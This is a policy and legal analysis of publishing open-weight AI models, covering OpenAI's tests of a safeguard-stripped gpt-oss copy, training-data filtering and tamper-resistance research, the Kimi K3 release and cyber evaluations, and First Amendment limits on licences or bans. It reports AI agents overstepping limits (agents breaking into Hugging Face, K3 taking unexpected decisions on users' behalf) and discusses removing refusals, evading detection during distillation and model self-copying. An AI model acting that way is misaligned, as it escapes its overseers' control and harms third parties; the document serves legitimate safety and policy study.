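OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models; SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats; and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. The reviewers received an early draft and some confidential details, and had one hour to question the researchers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they marked as highly urgent. For example, it added the test on unpublished protocols, whose answers the model could not have seen in training.

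OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations: to use stronger supporting software in all the tests, to drop the test on published protocols from its criteria, and to calculate how much an open model adds by answering questions that closed models refuse. On the third, OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its test questions, so the calculation would show little. This is true only because most of the questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. Closed models would presumably refuse real requests for help with a weapon far more often, so an open model that never refuses would add more.

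METR (2025), which made 17 recommendations of its own, says its review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI would consider only changes it could make within 14 business days with data it could obtain. A trial of whether the model helps novices do better in a real laboratory could hardly have been done in that time.

SecureBio also ran its own tests and found the altered gpt-oss generally better than DeepSeek R1-0528 but less reliable than o3. It finished before the two newer open models came out, so the finding that they had caught up with gpt-oss comes from OpenAI alone.

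### Testing the shipped model answers a different question

As released, gpt-oss-120b gave no unsafe answers in OpenAI's standard test of requests for help with violent crime, and it resisted 98 to 99 percent of a set of known jailbreak prompts. After OpenAI altered the model, it refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities.

Testing the shipped model shows how it behaves when used as the developer intended, while testing an altered copy shows what the model knows and can do. A regulator may learn most of what matters about a hosted model from the first test, because the company keeps the weights and decides who may fine-tune them. Once the weights are published, refusals still help ordinary users and companies that host the model unchanged, but a person planning an attack will look for an altered copy.

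If a law required developers to show that a model refuses at least 95 percent of requests for help with weapons, Larch, the imaginary model from earlier sections, would pass, even though an afternoon of fine-tuning removes its refusals. The law would also encourage its developer to add more refusal training instead of safeguards that are harder to remove. Casper and colleagues see a similar danger in today's voluntary testing, where the lack of common tests on altered models may lead developers to rely on superficial safeguards.

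California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required tests of altered versions. SB 53 does not expressly do so, and probably would not have applied to gpt-oss anyway. OpenAI says that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, that is less than 10²⁵ operations, under a tenth of the threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Even if those laws had been in force in August 2025, none would have required a transparency report on gpt-oss.

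OpenAI ran the tests voluntarily, and other developers can skip them. Özcan and colleagues point out that a model one company considers too dangerous to release can be published by another after minimal testing. Their example is Meta, which in 2025 published its most advanced open models without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

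Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the model. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it. Researchers at EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute ran the most thorough public test of this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025).

The researchers trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove biology relevant to weapons. The filter first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen". A small classifier could then read the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones, such as a leaflet on hospital hygiene. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing as training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which meant losing more than 8 percent of the total,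 including many harmless documents.

The researchers then tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is close to weapons work but not dangerous itself. They first removed some questions, because a model could score 46 percent on the full set by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. On the hardest version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge.

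The filtered models also withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning meant to restore the missing knowledge as models with the best safeguards added after training. The researchers fine-tuned them on relevant biology for up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights), using about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Harmless fine-tuning, of the kind a business might do on its own documents, quickly undid the safeguards added after training but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

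This is good evidence that filtering can work, but it comes from small models. They had 6.9 billion weights, about a seventeenth as many as gpt-oss-120b, and the researchers did not train them to compete even with other models of their size. Multiple-choice questions are also a weak test of whether a model could guide someone through months of laboratory work. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run more. They think an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good data, which might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help, but they did not test this.

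OpenAI had less success when it filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and used roughly half as much of several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not halved. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the reduction had no substantial effect.

The two results are compatible. Halving a dataset leaves half of it, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the whole subject. The two OpenAI models may also have differed in other ways. Casper and colleagues say that no one can compare such results precisely because developers publish too little about how much they filter. On the evidence so far, they think filtering works for broad fields of science and engineering, but not for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as producing abusive text.

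They leave open whether filtering can limit hacking ability, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Removing everything useful for breaking into networks would probably also make a model worse at securing them. This is a problem for lawmakers because, after *Corley*, the DVD case, a ban on publishing a model would be easier to defend in court for hacking than for biology, while filtering, the alternative to a ban, looks more promising for biology.

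For biology, Larch's developer could cite *Deep Ignorance* as evidence that a state has a narrower option than a ban. The state would answer that nobody has publicly shown that the paper's method works in a model as large as Larch.

### When the user supplies the missing information

A model can explain something it hasn't learned if the information is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked the models to answer them with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary.

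OpenAI trained gpt-oss to search the web, and web browsing accounted for much of the altered version's improvement in biology. A model trained on filtered data could use a search tool to look up some of the information its developer removed.

The researchers found a partial remedy in circuit breaking, which they applied after the initial training to scramble a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Models with this safeguard had trouble answering even when given the summary. But fine-tuning weakened the safeguard, and all the defences failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied information. Casper and colleagues still listed this as an unsolved problem in 2026.

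How much danger remains depends on how easy the information is to find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model adds little if anyone can find the paper with a simple search, because a person could read it without the model. The model adds more if the information is scattered across hundreds of papers and the user doesn't know which of them matter. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a model that lacks virology knowledge may also be bad at finding the right virology papers. As far as Casper and colleagues know, nobody has tested this in large models. If it is true, filtering protects more than the open-book test suggests, because in that test the researchers had already found the right paper for the model.

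### Training a model to resist tampering

Other researchers try to make a finished model hard to alter. Some train it while simulating attacks on it, and others try to erase particular knowledge, which they call unlearning. Developers of these defences often report that they hold against thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other people test the defences, the best last only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

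The likely reason is that training at this stage mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge without removing it, so a little more training makes that knowledge usable again. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents of deliberately wrong biology to the training data, hoping the model would learn false facts instead of true ones. It didn't help, and the model's score on the biology test often went up. They suspect that even wrong biology taught the model enough about the subject to guess better.

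Defences are hard to rank because studies have used different attacks and measured success differently. *TamperBench* (2026) is meant to fix this with a common set of tests, which its developers used to compare 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering. The tests make defences comparable but do not establish how much resistance is enough. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars in computing. If so, a defence that holds for a few hundred steps stops careless users but hardly delays determined ones.

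### What a law could reasonably require

The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that developers are adopting "defence-in-depth", which combines safeguards in training, deployment and post-release monitoring so that one layer can catch what another misses. Publishing the weights removes most of these layers. Anyone running the model can switch off the filters around it, and the developer can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it, as it could with a hosted service. Only the safeguards built into the weights remain. Of these, keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model has the best evidence behind it, though only in biology, in small models, and for users who cannot supply the knowledge themselves.

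A law could not reasonably require safeguards that nobody can remove. According to Casper and colleagues, people can undo any model's safeguards with enough data and fine-tuning. No developer could meet such a duty for a capable model, so it would work as a ban on publishing and face the same First Amendment objections. An early draft of SB 1047 came close to imposing such a duty.

OpenAI has shown that a developer could meet a duty to test an altered copy of a model before release. To be useful, the test would have to give the model search tools, because filtered models do much better when given the right text. The legislature would also have to specify how capable an attacker the developer must imitate. OpenAI used its own best training tools and assumed a budget in the millions, which a university lab could not match. Test scores are facts, so a state could defend a duty to publish them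 more easily than a duty to publish opinions about catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's test results supported the release it wanted to make. Under a law that required only testing and disclosure, the company could have published gpt-oss even if the altered version had reached OpenAI's High capability threshold.

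## Kimi K3: the risk coverage lost when a strong model is published

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion weights, about 24 times as many as the larger gpt-oss model. It published the weights eleven days later. Between the announcement and the release, the US government accused Moonshot of building K3 with stolen American technology, and British and American testers found K3 better at hacking than the previous best open model. No American law could have stopped the release. K3 is therefore a good case for measuring what lawmakers lose when a developer publishes a strong model's weights.

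### What Moonshot published

Moonshot first offered K3 through its own website and paid services. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI acknowledges that K3 still trails the best closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but reports a small gap on many tests. On DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, K3 scored 67.5, against 73 for Sol, 70 for Fable 5 and 46.2 for GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. Moonshot ran K3's test itself, but K3's score on the official leaderboard is nearly the same, at 67.3.

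The company published much less about safety. The launch post and the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, give scores for dozens of tests of coding, office work, reasoning and vision, but none for help with weapons or resistance to jailbreaks. The abstract of the technical report, also called *Kimi K3* (2026), lists the same kinds of test. One of Moonshot's own coding tests includes cybersecurity tasks, and the model card reports how often rival models' safeguards stepped in. Fable 5 refused a task or passed it to a weaker model 14 times out of 80, and Sol refused 10 times, but the card gives no count for K3. NVIDIA, whose catalogue includes K3, lists the size and sources of the training data as undisclosed.

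While K3's weights were still private, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the model's hacking ability, and they published preliminary results on 23 July, according to CAISI (2026). They ran only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, and they ran no biology tests. US law gave officials no power to delay the release of the weights until testing was finished, and the August testing framework did not cover Chinese open models.

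### The accusation of copying

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot used Anthropic's Fable model to help develop K3. The alleged method was distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, which many developers do legitimately. He alleged that Moonshot did it covertly and on a large scale, switching between ways of accessing the model to avoid detection (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). Anthropic had previously accused Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude.

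Moonshot denied the accusations, according to Antena 3's *CNN*, a Romanian version of a CNN report. China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected them and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to a summary by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, titled *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Researchers complained that the White House had shown no evidence, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

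The dates partly support the sceptics. Anthropic announced Fable 5 on 9 June and switched it off three days later, so Moonshot had little time to make it the main source of a model that launched on 16 July. But Moonshot could have used Fable 5 late in training, or earlier Claude models for longer.

If the accusation is true, Anthropic's monitoring and account bans failed to keep some of a hosted model's abilities out of a model that anyone can download. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions or of adding offenders to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. Either would hurt Moonshot, but every downloaded copy would keep working. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggests that the focus on theft could let the administration act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting open models.

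### Which controls survive publication

California's SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, but a legislature could require much more of a company that hosts its own model, including every control in the table below. How publishing the weights affects these controls depends on who runs the model.

| Control | Developer hosts the model | Another company hosts the published weights | A user runs the weights privately |
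|---|---|---|---|
| Use monitoring | Works for all users | Works for that host's customers | Lost |
| Account bans | Work, though people can open new accounts | Weak, because a banned customer can go to another host | Lost |
| Customer checks | Work | Work where the law binds the host | Lost, except for checks on people who rent the computers |
| Staged access, with trusted users first | Works | Lost, because anyone can already download the file | Lost |
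| Patching | Reaches every user at once | Reaches that host's customers | Depends on the user installing it |
| Withdrawal | Works | Ends one service and leaves the others | Lost |
| Incident logs | Work | Work, but each host has only part of the record | Lost, unless the user keeps logs and police obtain them |

Suppose a customer asks a host to help K3 break into a hospital's network, and the host closes the account. The customer could start again with another company that afternoon. On the day the weights came out, the programmer Simon Willison found seven companies already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, and most charged the same price as Moonshot (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A law requiring hosts to share the names of people they ban would help, but it would reduce privacy somewhat and hurt customers whom a host banned by mistake.

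K3's licence requires a hosting business with more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, according to Willison. This would apply to Amazon and Microsoft. If financial sanctions from the Treasury prevented such agreements, the large American cloud companies would probably drop K3. Those hosts would be the easiest to supervise under a US law, so the sanctions might reduce coverage by moving some users to foreign hosts or private machines.

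### Who can run K3 privately

K3 stores most of its 2.8 trillion weights in four bits, or half a byte, each. At that size, all the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, and the download is 1.56 terabytes. A computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for the smaller gpt-oss model, could hold about one hundredth of K3.

Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, to run K3 efficiently, but one large server can hold the model. Dell's hosted copy of Moonshot's model card lists one compatible Dell server, the XE9780 with Nvidia B300 chips. A server of this type has eight chips with just over 2 terabytes of memory in total, and probably costs several hundred thousand dollars.

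Renting is much cheaper than buying. If a cloud company charged $5 an hour per chip, eight chips would cost $40 an hour. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens that K3 writes, so renting would cost less than Moonshot's service only if the renter generated more than 2.5 million tokens an hour (ignoring the smaller charge for prompts). Someone who wants help with letters or code has no financial reason to rent. A hospital with confidential records or a criminal might pay extra for privacy.

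A patient user can manage with less. K3 uses only about 104 billion of its weights, or roughly 52 gigabytes, for each token, so the full file can sit in ordinary memory, which is cheaper than accelerator memory. A machine that reads 400 gigabytes a second from memory could produce at most seven or eight tokens a second, so a 2,000-token answer would take over four minutes, which is slow but usable. An automated cyberattack could take far longer. AISI allows a model up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated corporate attack. Much of that is text the model rereads, but writing just a tenth of it would take this machine about two weeks.

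A rule on hosts would therefore reach most people who use K3 but miss some of those with the money and motive to avoid it. Nobody can reliably estimate the share it would miss, because Moonshot cannot count the private copies in use. Lawmakers could extend the rule to companies that rent out accelerators, and require them to check the identity of anyone who rents eight or more of the best chips. The rental company would then know who its customers were, but would not normally see what they asked the model to do.

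Smaller models weaken both rules. Anyone with a good home computer can run gpt-oss-20b without a host or a rented chip. People with a copy of K3 can also train a smaller model on its answers, a technique Kratsios accused Moonshot of using, and no company would have logs of the training. K3's size gives regulators some leverage only until a model that fits on one chip can do what K3 does.

### How far open models trail closed ones

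The best public evidence on the lag concerns hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, UK AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need ten years of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

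AISI also ran "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model seven months older. AISI therefore puts open models' lag behind closed ones at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. It thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models, because it did not tune the models for the tasks.

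Other estimates are similar. In June, an AISI official put the gap at five to seven months (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gave four to eight months, based on external data.

The lag of six to ten months measured on older models is more convincing if it also predicts later ones. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so the lag predicts an open equivalent between May and September 2026. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks in about April, slightly before that window, and GLM-5.2 matched it on the simulated attack in June, within it.

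GPT-5.5, a closed model from April 2026, is a harder test of the four-to-seven-month lag. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it was the second model to finish one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. With that lag, an open model would be able to do this between August and November 2026. K3 finished "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts in July, so the first open success came slightly earlier than predicted.

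But K3 was far less reliable than the best closed models. On average, it reached step 17 of 32, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5, and the two most capable of those completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts. Counting from CAISI's July assessment, an equally reliable open model would be expected between November 2026 and February 2027, or sooner if the closed models reached that level before July. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview made in April.

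The lag gives defenders time to repair software with the best closed models before attackers can download similar ones. A law requiring staged access for closed models would help defenders make better use of those months, but it could not lengthen the lag.

### Cyberattacks

K3 clearly adds to what open models could already do. It scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks that involve turning known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser into working attacks, while GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. In the simulated company attack, GLM-5.2 reached only step 11 on average. But K3 never achieved ExploitBench's most serious result, which is running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

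Hosted models that are better at hacking than K3 already exist, but this is less reassuring about K3's marginal risk than it seems. CAISI switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. The model may refuse an attacker's request, and the provider may report him or close his account. K3's safeguards did not stop it attempting attacks even when Moonshot hosted it, and its users can remove whatever refusals remain. K3 may therefore be more useful to an attacker who cannot reliably get past the closed models' safeguards, even though it is weaker at hacking.

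The amount of harm that would follow is uncertain because the simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a path for the attacker. CAISI concludes that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it and gives it initial access to the network. A group that already knows how to get into such systems would mostly save labour, and might attack more companies at once.

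Of the three dangers, this is probably the one that rules on hosts still cover best. An automated attack needs a lot of tokens, so an attacker with little money will prefer a hosted service, and long runs against someone else's network are fairly easy to notice in the service's logs. But a well-funded criminal group can rent or buy its own server.

### Biological misuse

The public evidence on K3 is too thin to make the same estimate for biology. CAISI and AISI tested only hacking, and AISI warns readers not to extend its results to other abilities. Moonshot reports that K3 scored 93.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and that Fable 5 scored 92.6. K3's score suggests it knows a lot of science, but the test doesn't measure whether it could help a novice through laboratory work.

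AISI said in December 2025 that the best models outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended chemistry and biology questions, writing protocols and solving laboratory problems. If open models lag by the usual four to eight months, one with these abilities would arrive roughly between April and August 2026, and K3's weights came out in that window. This timing is a reason to test K3 for these abilities and weak evidence that it has them.

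A first test would not have been difficult. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes 322 questions that virologists wrote to measure the practical know-how needed for laboratory work in virology. It also notes that automated tests, expert attempts to break a model and trials with human volunteers each assume a different kind of attacker. A poor score on the virology questions would have been reassuring, but a good score would have proved little.

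*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) covers dual-use knowledge, which helps both legitimate research and weapons work. The audit compared Moonshot's filtered service with the published weights running on another company's servers without that filter. This is close to the comparison a regulator would want. However, only Moonshot's service reasoned before answering, so a difference in results could come from the reasoning rather than the missing filter.

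Hosting rules probably lose the most coverage here. A person who wants advice on growing a pathogen needs a modest number of good answers over several months, which even a slow private machine can provide. The useful controls on a hosted model, such as monitoring and account bans, depend on seeing the conversation. With a private copy of K3, the remaining controls lie outside the model, such as checks on people who order synthetic DNA.

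The marginal risk also depends heavily on who is using the model. A trained virologist may gain little from K3. A novice might gain more, but would also need equipment and practical skill, and could already ask older open models. Separating K3's contribution from these other factors would require a trial with novices, and Moonshot's launch documents do not report one.

### Loss of control

Moonshot warns that K3 shows "excessive proactiveness". When K3 runs into a small problem or an unclear instruction, it may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf, so Moonshot advises people to write explicit limits into its instructions. This is far less serious than evading human control, which California's law counts as catastrophic. Moonshot could reduce the fault for everyone who uses its own service by updating that service, but people running the July weights have to limit K3 themselves.

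If agents running on a developer's servers misbehave, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face, the developer can stop them all and study the logs. A private user can switch off his own copy of K3, but he may not notice the problem or want to stop it, and he has no duty under the state laws to report it. Moonshot would probably hear about the incident only if the victim worked out which model was responsible.

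K3's size makes it somewhat harder for the model to copy itself to other machines. The file would take about three and a half hours to download at a gigabit a second, and the copy would then need a server that few organisations own. The server's owner would probably notice that all eight of its best chips were busy. A model small enough for a home computer could run on far more machines.

K3 changes this danger less than any other today, because the most capable agents are still closed models and their developers can make the same mistakes. The loss of coverage here could become the largest if open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, because withdrawal is the main remedy for a model that behaves badly in a way nobody predicted.

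### Defenders and outside researchers

The developer's loss of control can also help people who defend networks, as in Hugging Face's July investigation, which closed models' safeguards had hindered. K3's weights came out only at the end of that month, so weaker open models were probably enough for that work. The refusals in Moonshot's coding test may reflect the same problem with safeguards, although the counts don't show how many of the refused tasks a cautious company should have allowed.

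A hosted provider could approve defenders in advance and relax its safeguards for them. That would help large security companies most, while a hospital's technical staff in the middle of an attack might not have time to apply. Open models can also be much cheaper to run, according to AISI. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task at advertised prices and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, though attackers benefit from the lower price too.

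It is hard to say whether attackers or defenders gain more from a published model. Defenders can use it to find a flaw, but then somebody has to write a fix and thousands of organisations have to install it, while an attacker needs to find only one that hasn't. That is a reason to give defenders the model first. But many small organisations would never be on a list of trusted partners, so publication may be their first chance to use a capable model.

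Outside scrutiny is a stronger argument for publication in K3's case, because Moonshot itself disclosed so little. CAISI and AISI could run only some of their tests while Moonshot hosted the model. Two weeks after the weights came out, Agarwal could test them on another company's servers, without Moonshot's filter. Some research on how models work, including part of AISI's, also needs the weights. But if a researcher finds a dangerous ability in K3 now, nobody can withdraw the weights. Giving a few testers private access before release would provide much of the same knowledge in time to act on it, if the developer agreed to wait for the results.

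### Releases that US law cannot stop

The two best open hacking models in the summer of 2026, GLM-5.2 and then K3, both came from China. If Congress had banned American companies from publishing comparable weights, attackers could still have downloaded both. On this evidence, a US ban would have placed some burden on American developers and researchers while providing very little protection against cyberattacks. It would have provided more if an American laboratory had been about to publish a better model than K3.

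A US law could still reach part of K3's use by regulating American hosts and American companies that rent out chips, whoever made the model. It might also reach Moonshot's paid service where Moonshot sells it to Americans. It is unclear whether SB 53's transparency duties cover K3, partly because Moonshot did not state in its launch post how much computing power the training took.

The Chinese government may restrict these releases. On 16 October 2026 its Ministry of Commerce proposed 40 additions to China's list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Some of them cover AI models, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). While officials consider comments on the draft, companies must already register certain exports of the listed technologies, including licensing them abroad. Releasing a model under a public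 licence that anyone in the world can accept arguably counts as licensing it abroad. But ChinaTalk notes that what counts as exporting a model is unclear, and the draft may change.

The proposal came almost three months too late to affect K3. If Beijing started refusing licences for later models, American restrictions would achieve more than they could have in July, because Chinese laboratories would no longer be publishing alternatives.

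## Four ways to write a rule on open-weight release

A legislature worried about dangerous open-weight models could require a licence before publication, ban some releases, require tests and disclosure, or make careless publishers pay for the harm they contribute to. To compare these approaches, suppose Congress is choosing between four short statutes. The American company that trained Larch, the imaginary model from earlier sections, wants to publish the model's weights. Each statute defines a covered model as a general model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or an altered copy of one.

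### A licence before publication

> No person may publish the weights of a covered model without a licence. The Agency may refuse a licence only if it proves that the model, or a copy altered for less than $1 million, gives expert-level help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. It must decide within 30 days, and the applicant may appeal immediately to a federal court.

If weights are speech, this rule is a prior restraint. It avoids the main faults of the encryption rules in *Bernstein*, which gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and did not provide for judicial review.

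Mark and Scher think a licensing system could survive a First Amendment challenge. They distinguish a "classic" prior restraint, which forbids a publication outright, from an "administrative" one, which requires permission. They say an administrative restraint is lawful if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and the government has to justify each refusal. These conditions largely repeat the *Freedman* safeguards. They add that a content-neutral system doesn't need the safeguards.

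That last claim comes from *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a unanimous Supreme Court decision. Chicago required a permit for park events of more than 50 people. Officials had 28 days to decide and could refuse only on thirteen listed grounds, according to the Free Speech Center at MTSU. A group that wanted to legalise marijuana argued that the city had to follow *Freedman*. The Court disagreed because the permit rule didn't depend on what people said. But Mark and Scher overstate the ruling slightly, since the Court still required adequate standards for officials and effective review by judges.

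*Thomas* helps the licence less than it first appears. A park official can decide whether a rally fits on the lawn without knowing what the speakers will say, but an official deciding on Larch would have to read its answers about pathogens and judge how useful they are. Mark and Scher accept that a court might well call such tests content-based, in which case *Thomas* would not apply. Parks also have limited room, and a group refused one Saturday can ask for another, whereas Larch's weights take up nobody else's space and a refusal would last as long as the model remained dangerous.

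Mark and Scher argue, as a fallback, that the licence could pass strict scrutiny if officials took precise danger thresholds from the companies' own safety policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. They also concede that mandatory safety tests could change what models say about unrelated subjects, citing an experiment in which models trained to write insecure code sometimes became malicious in conversations about other things.

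Their proposal has a more basic problem. They model it on the approval of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors, where the company has to show that its product is safe, but their list of safeguards requires the government to justify a refusal. If Larch's tests are inconclusive on the thirtieth day, the company would be refused a licence under a drug-style system but would get one under the statute above. The deadline makes the licence easier to defend, but it also makes it easier to get, because good evidence about biology could require a laboratory trial with novices, which may take longer than 30 days.

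There is little precedent for licensing the publication of software. Mark and Scher list several cases in which courts upheld restrictions on software, but *Corley* and *Green* concerned a ban that Congress wrote, and *Vartuli* concerned the registration of people selling trading advice. In *United States v. Alavi* (2008), also on their list, the court let the government prosecute an engineer for illegally exporting nuclear simulation software. None of these cases shows that an agency may decide in advance what someone can publish to the world.

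If weights are not speech, the licence needs only a rational basis, and Congress could make the company prove that Larch is safe. Mark and Scher expect courts to hold that weights are not speech because they resemble object code. They say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code in *Bernstein*, but the panel took no position on whether it is protected. Mark and Scher still advise lawmakers to plan for weights to receive a high level of protection. Congress would also have to pass a new law, because courts expect it to give an agency clear authority for a power this large.

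The licence would recover more coverage than any of the other rules. If the Agency refused one, Larch would remain a hosted model, and the company could still log its use, ban accounts and withdraw it. The licence would not apply to laboratories abroad, and an American company could avoid it by training a model with slightly fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Someone determined could also upload the weights anonymously.

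A less obvious way around the statute would be to publish the model in two parts. The company could get a licence for a version of Larch trained without dangerous biology, and someone else could later publish a small file of extra weights that restored the missing knowledge. The statute covers altered copies, but a court might not treat the small file as a copy.

David Sacks and other critics make a different objection, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). They argue that strict rules on open models could protect the largest companies by making it harder for rivals to release competing ones. The statute's high threshold spares most small developers but, as with SB 1047, start-ups could lose access to large companies' models. Nobel and colleagues warn that some licensing proposals set conditions that no open model could meet. For example, a licence that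 required the developer to be able to patch every copy would in effect ban open models.

### A ban above a defined capability

> No person may publish the weights of a model if a copy with its safeguards removed scores above 60 percent on the Agency's test of laboratory help with dangerous pathogens. A court may forbid a publication that would violate this section, and may impose a penalty of up to 3 percent of the publisher's yearly revenue.

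Under this rule, the company tests Larch and uses the score to decide whether it may publish. The company doesn't need permission, and if the government disagrees, it has to go to court. The closest decided case is *Corley*, which upheld a ban that Congress had written and a court enforced. A penalty after publication is not a prior restraint, but if weights are speech, an order that stops publication in advance is one, and the government would need to meet a much stricter standard.

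In 1971 the government asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused in *New York Times Co. v. United States*. The Court's joint opinion held only that the government had not met its heavy burden, so lawyers look for a test in the justices' separate opinions. Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice Byron White, would have required proof that disclosure "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Justice William Brennan was stricter. Even for a temporary order, he would have required proof that publication would inevitably and directly cause something like the loss of a troopship at sea.

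Larch would probably fail both tests. After publication, someone would have to download the file, remove its refusals, decide to attack, obtain equipment and succeed in the laboratory. Each step might be likely enough to worry a regulator, but the government couldn't say that disaster would "surely" follow.

No statute authorised the government to stop the newspapers, and Justices White and Stewart both suggested that an act of Congress might make a difference. White also wrote that failing to get an injunction did not prevent a later criminal prosecution. A ban passed by Congress would therefore be easier to defend than a letter from a cabinet secretary, and its penalties would be easier to defend than its injunctions.

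**The hydrogen bomb article.** Eight years later, a federal judge did stop a publication. In February 1979 the political magazine *The Progressive* sent the Department of Energy an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked officials to check its accuracy. They replied that it contained secret data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the federal district court in Wisconsin barred the magazine from publishing the technical parts. He believed his order was the first of its kind in American history.

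Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner by steering its scientists away from dead ends, though he did not think it would let just anyone make one. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote. He based his decision on the "disparity of risk": wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom, which a later court could repair, while wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war. He also thought the case was very different from the Pentagon Papers because the Atomic Energy Act specifically restricted this kind of data.

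Suppose a judge thinks there is a 2 percent chance that publishing Larch would lead to a catastrophe. The government would lose under Stewart's test, but it might win under Warren's, because Warren gave so much weight to the size of the harm. Warren's reasoning is the best authority for an order against Larch. He also thought the magazine could argue against nuclear secrecy without the technical details, and Larch's developer could similarly publish its paper and code without the weights.

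Warren's ruling carries little legal weight, however. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, and an appeals court vacated this injunction, though the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* says that the ruling still provides precedent for decisions about classified information. His way of comparing risks could also let judges stop a great deal of scientific publishing, because almost any powerful technology has some small chance of contributing to a disaster.

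**Support for terrorist groups.** The Supreme Court decision that best supports the ban's penalties is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). An American group wanted to help two organisations that the government had designated as terrorist, one Kurdish and one Sri Lankan, including by training them in peaceful ways to resolve conflicts. The Court upheld a law that made this a crime, and did not require the government to show that the training would lead to any particular attack.

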